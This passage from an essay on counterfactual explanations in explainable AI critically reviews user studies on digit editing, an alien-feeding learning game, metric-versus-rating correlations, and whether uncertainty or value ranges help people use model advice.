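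| CEM | 0.59 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| REVISE | 0.33 | 0.23 | 1.04 | 0.32 |

Dropout separates people's edits from the rest most clearly. REVISE ranks first and people's edits third on LOF, but REVISE ranks last on the dropout mean and IM1.

Human edits may score better under dropout for reasons that have little to do with realism. A search for a small change tends to stop soon after the label flips. The editing tool apparently didn't show people the network's current label, so they had good reason to keep editing until the digit was unmistakable.

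The doodles also show why a low spread isn't enough. REVISE had the lowest spread, 0.03 compared with 0.15 for people, but its mean probability for the target class was only 0.16. The most probable of five categories always has a probability of at least 0.2, so dropout can't have put all of REVISE's images in the target class. The dropout passes mostly agreed with one another, but often on a different class.

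The researchers averaged all the participants' versions of each image before scoring, so the table's first row describes average drawings rather than individual ones. The finding that people make large edits still holds, because the distance from the original to an average drawing can't exceed the average distance to the individual drawings. But an average of 42 drawings of a 5 is probably smoother and more typical than most of them, which may explain some of its similarity to the prototypes.

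Delaney and colleagues conclude that people prefer explanations based on prototypes. Their experiment shows what people draw when asked to help a program, but participants didn't choose between explanations or judge whether images were realistic. In the abstract of the journal version, Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2024) attribute the difference between people and machines to "explanation goals". Someone repairing a 5 wants it to be clearly a 5, while someone asking why the program classified it as a 3 may want to know which few pixels caused the error.

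### Learning what to feed an alien

In *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022) tested whether plausible counterfactuals help people learn. In their online game, players fed a pack of aliens by choosing amounts of five plants, and the pack grew or shrank depending on the diet. Players had 12 rounds to make the pack as large as possible. After every second round, they saw which choices would have given better results.

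One group saw the closest counterfactuals, while the other saw only what the researchers call computationally plausible counterfactuals, which come from the training data. The researchers expected the second group to learn more, because representative examples should help people form an accurate picture of the data.

The hidden rule was that growth increased with the amount of plant 2, but only if the diet also included one or two leaves of plant 4 or at least four leaves of plant 5. A decision tree trained on data that followed this rule determined how the pack grew.

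The researchers recruited 100 people and excluded 26 for reasons such as failing attention checks, which left 40 in the closest group and 34 in the plausible group. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, the closest group's packs did better than the plausible group's as the game went on, and the paper reports significant differences in rounds 11 and 12. The two groups still rated the feedback almost equally helpful on average (3.70 and 3.64).

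The evidence for a difference is weaker than it looks. The paper's test statistics for the last two rounds appear to be swapped, since each fits the other round's effect size and p-value. With them switched back, the p-value of 0.012 for round 11 is the uncorrected result. Correcting for 12 comparisons would raise it to about 0.14, leaving only round 12 significant.

Pack size also compounds, since each round multiplies it by a growth factor between 0 and 2. Ten aliens become 89 after 12 rounds at a steady factor of 1.2, and 233 at 1.3. So a large gap at the end can come from a small advantage in earlier rounds. Comparing the final growth factors would have shown more directly how well people were choosing by the end.

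The most important limitation is what "plausible" meant in the game. The researchers started with a dataset that contained every possible diet 100 times, then trained the tree on one entry in 300. If they chose these entries at random, about 28% of the possible diets appeared in the training data, and the rest were missing by chance, although they were just as likely under the original distribution. The missing diets are like an applicant at (5.5, 5.5) in the loan example, who fits the pattern of equal income and savings even if nobody with exactly those values has applied.

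The closest counterfactuals were therefore no more out-of-distribution than the plausible ones. The experiment shows that restricting counterfactuals to recorded examples can make them less useful by moving them further from the person's own choice. It doesn't show that people learn well from counterfactuals like (5, 3), which break the pattern in the data.

Kuhl and colleagues suggest that realism meant little to players, who had no idea what aliens normally eat. They also cite psychological research in which people found an imagined alternative more plausible the more it resembled what actually happened, so the players may have found the closest counterfactuals more plausible.

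Another possible explanation is that examples from the training data often differ from a player's choice in plants that don't matter. Someone who needed one more leaf of plant 4 might see that change alongside different amounts of plants 1 and 3. If that were the reason, the closest group should have been better at identifying the relevant plants. But its players classified 2.85 of the five plants correctly on average, compared with 3.21 in the plausible group, and the difference wasn't significant. Guessing would give an average of 2.5.

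### Why the two studies seem to disagree

The students correcting digits knew what a 5 should look like and were trying to produce one, while the players were trying to discover a rule they didn't know. Plausibility also meant closeness to a typical member of the class in the digit study, but presence in the training data in the study with players, and a training example can be highly unusual for its class.

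These differences are enough to explain the opposite results, although neither study isolates which one matters. Researchers could find out by showing new participants both the human edits and the minimal ones, and testing which help them predict the network's next mistake.

Which counterfactual is more useful to the loan applicant also depends on her goal, since (5, 3) helps her contest the refusal but (5, 5) is the better target to work towards. Neither study asked participants to choose a goal to pursue in their own lives, so the two studies provide little evidence about recourse.

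### Human ratings and computed scores

*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* comes closer to answering the question from 2021. Its 167 participants rated 85 counterfactuals about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease for plausibility and four other qualities. The researchers averaged the five ratings into a single quality score and compared it with seven computed metrics.

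Only the trust score correlated significantly with overall quality across the three datasets. The correlation was 0.31, so the trust score accounts for less than 10% of the variation in quality. The average distance to the nearest training examples, a more direct measure of closeness to the data, had a correlation with quality between −0.1 and 0.1.

Even the direction of the trust score result is uncertain. Participants answered on a scale from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no", so a lower number is a better rating. The researchers interpret the correlations as if higher were better but don't say that they reversed the scale. The average of 1.87 for understandability suggests that they didn't reverse it for the averages, since on a reversed scale it would mean that most people found the explanations hard to understand. If the correlations also use the original scale, people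 tended to give worse ratings to counterfactuals with higher trust scores.

The relationships also varied by dataset. For obesity, the trust score correlated with several ratings, including plausibility, but for heart disease, no metric correlated significantly with any rating. Combining metrics to predict ratings didn't help much either. Averaged over all the settings tested, even the best type of model did worse than guessing the mean rating.

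The weak correlations are partly to be expected, because individual raters agreed little with one another, which limits how well any metric can predict their ratings. All the counterfactuals also came from Proto-CF, which already aims for realism, so they may not have varied enough in plausibility to produce strong correlations. However, people seem to notice larger differences between methods. Delaney and colleagues describe experiments by Förster and colleagues in which participants rated counterfactuals from a newer method as more typical and realistic than those from the Wachter search.

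People may judge a counterfactual on more than the data. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, Domnich, Veski and colleagues (2025) analysed 196 people's ratings of 30 counterfactuals. The best predictors of satisfaction were feasibility (whether someone could make the suggested changes) and trust that the changes would achieve the desired outcome. Each person rated satisfaction, feasibility and trust, so a good general impression could have raised all three.

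People can find a counterfactual feasible and trust it even when the data don't support it. A loan applicant with savings of 3 may be able to raise her income from 3 to 5, and she may trust the bank's advice that this will get her the loan, even if no past applicant had an income of 5 and savings of 3. She can't know that none did without access to the bank's records.

### Telling people about the uncertainty

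Delaney and colleagues argue in a 2021 paper that giving uncertainty estimates with counterfactuals can protect people from overconfident and potentially harmful advice. They cite a study by McGrath and colleagues in which people were more likely to agree with a model's prediction when they saw how uncertain it was. But greater agreement helps only if the prediction is right. When a counterfactual is unsupported, a useful warning should make people less willing to follow the advice.

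Explanations don't reliably make people more cautious. The drawing study's review of earlier research describes an experiment with a simulated app that advised people with diabetes on insulin. Counterfactual explanations didn't help people predict the right answer, and people followed the app's advice even when it was wrong.

Other experiments have used counterfactuals to explain how confident a model is in its original prediction. *Improving Model Understanding and Trust with Counterfactual Explanations of Model Confidence* (2022) reports that such explanations improved understanding and trust in two studies. Presenting them as visualisations instead of examples increased trust and satisfaction in one domain but not the other. A later version, *Explaining Model Confidence Using Counterfactuals* (2023), leaves the question of whether people make better decisions to future work.

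*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) tested counterfactuals that give a range of values for each feature instead of a single value. In the study, 236 people estimated house prices with help from an AI model. They saw the model's prediction alone or with the importance of each feature, a single counterfactual or a range.

Only the group that saw ranges estimated prices significantly more accurately than the group without explanations. The researchers call this clear evidence that ranges are superior, but they found no significant differences between the three types of explanation. Ranges also didn't make people significantly better at predicting the model's output.

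People who had seen ranges were more likely than the control group to let the model make the estimate. This probably helped them, since people tended to make larger errors when they relied on themselves. When the researchers hid three of the ten features, the difference between the groups disappeared, and everyone relied on the model most of the time.

Participants in these experiments were never told how uncertain the counterfactual itself was. A range describes only which inputs the model would accept, although it may look like a statement of uncertainty. For the applicant with savings of 3, the bank's income model approves every income from 5 upwards. A method that reports ranges could therefore offer her a range with no upper limit, even though the bank has no records of anyone in that range.
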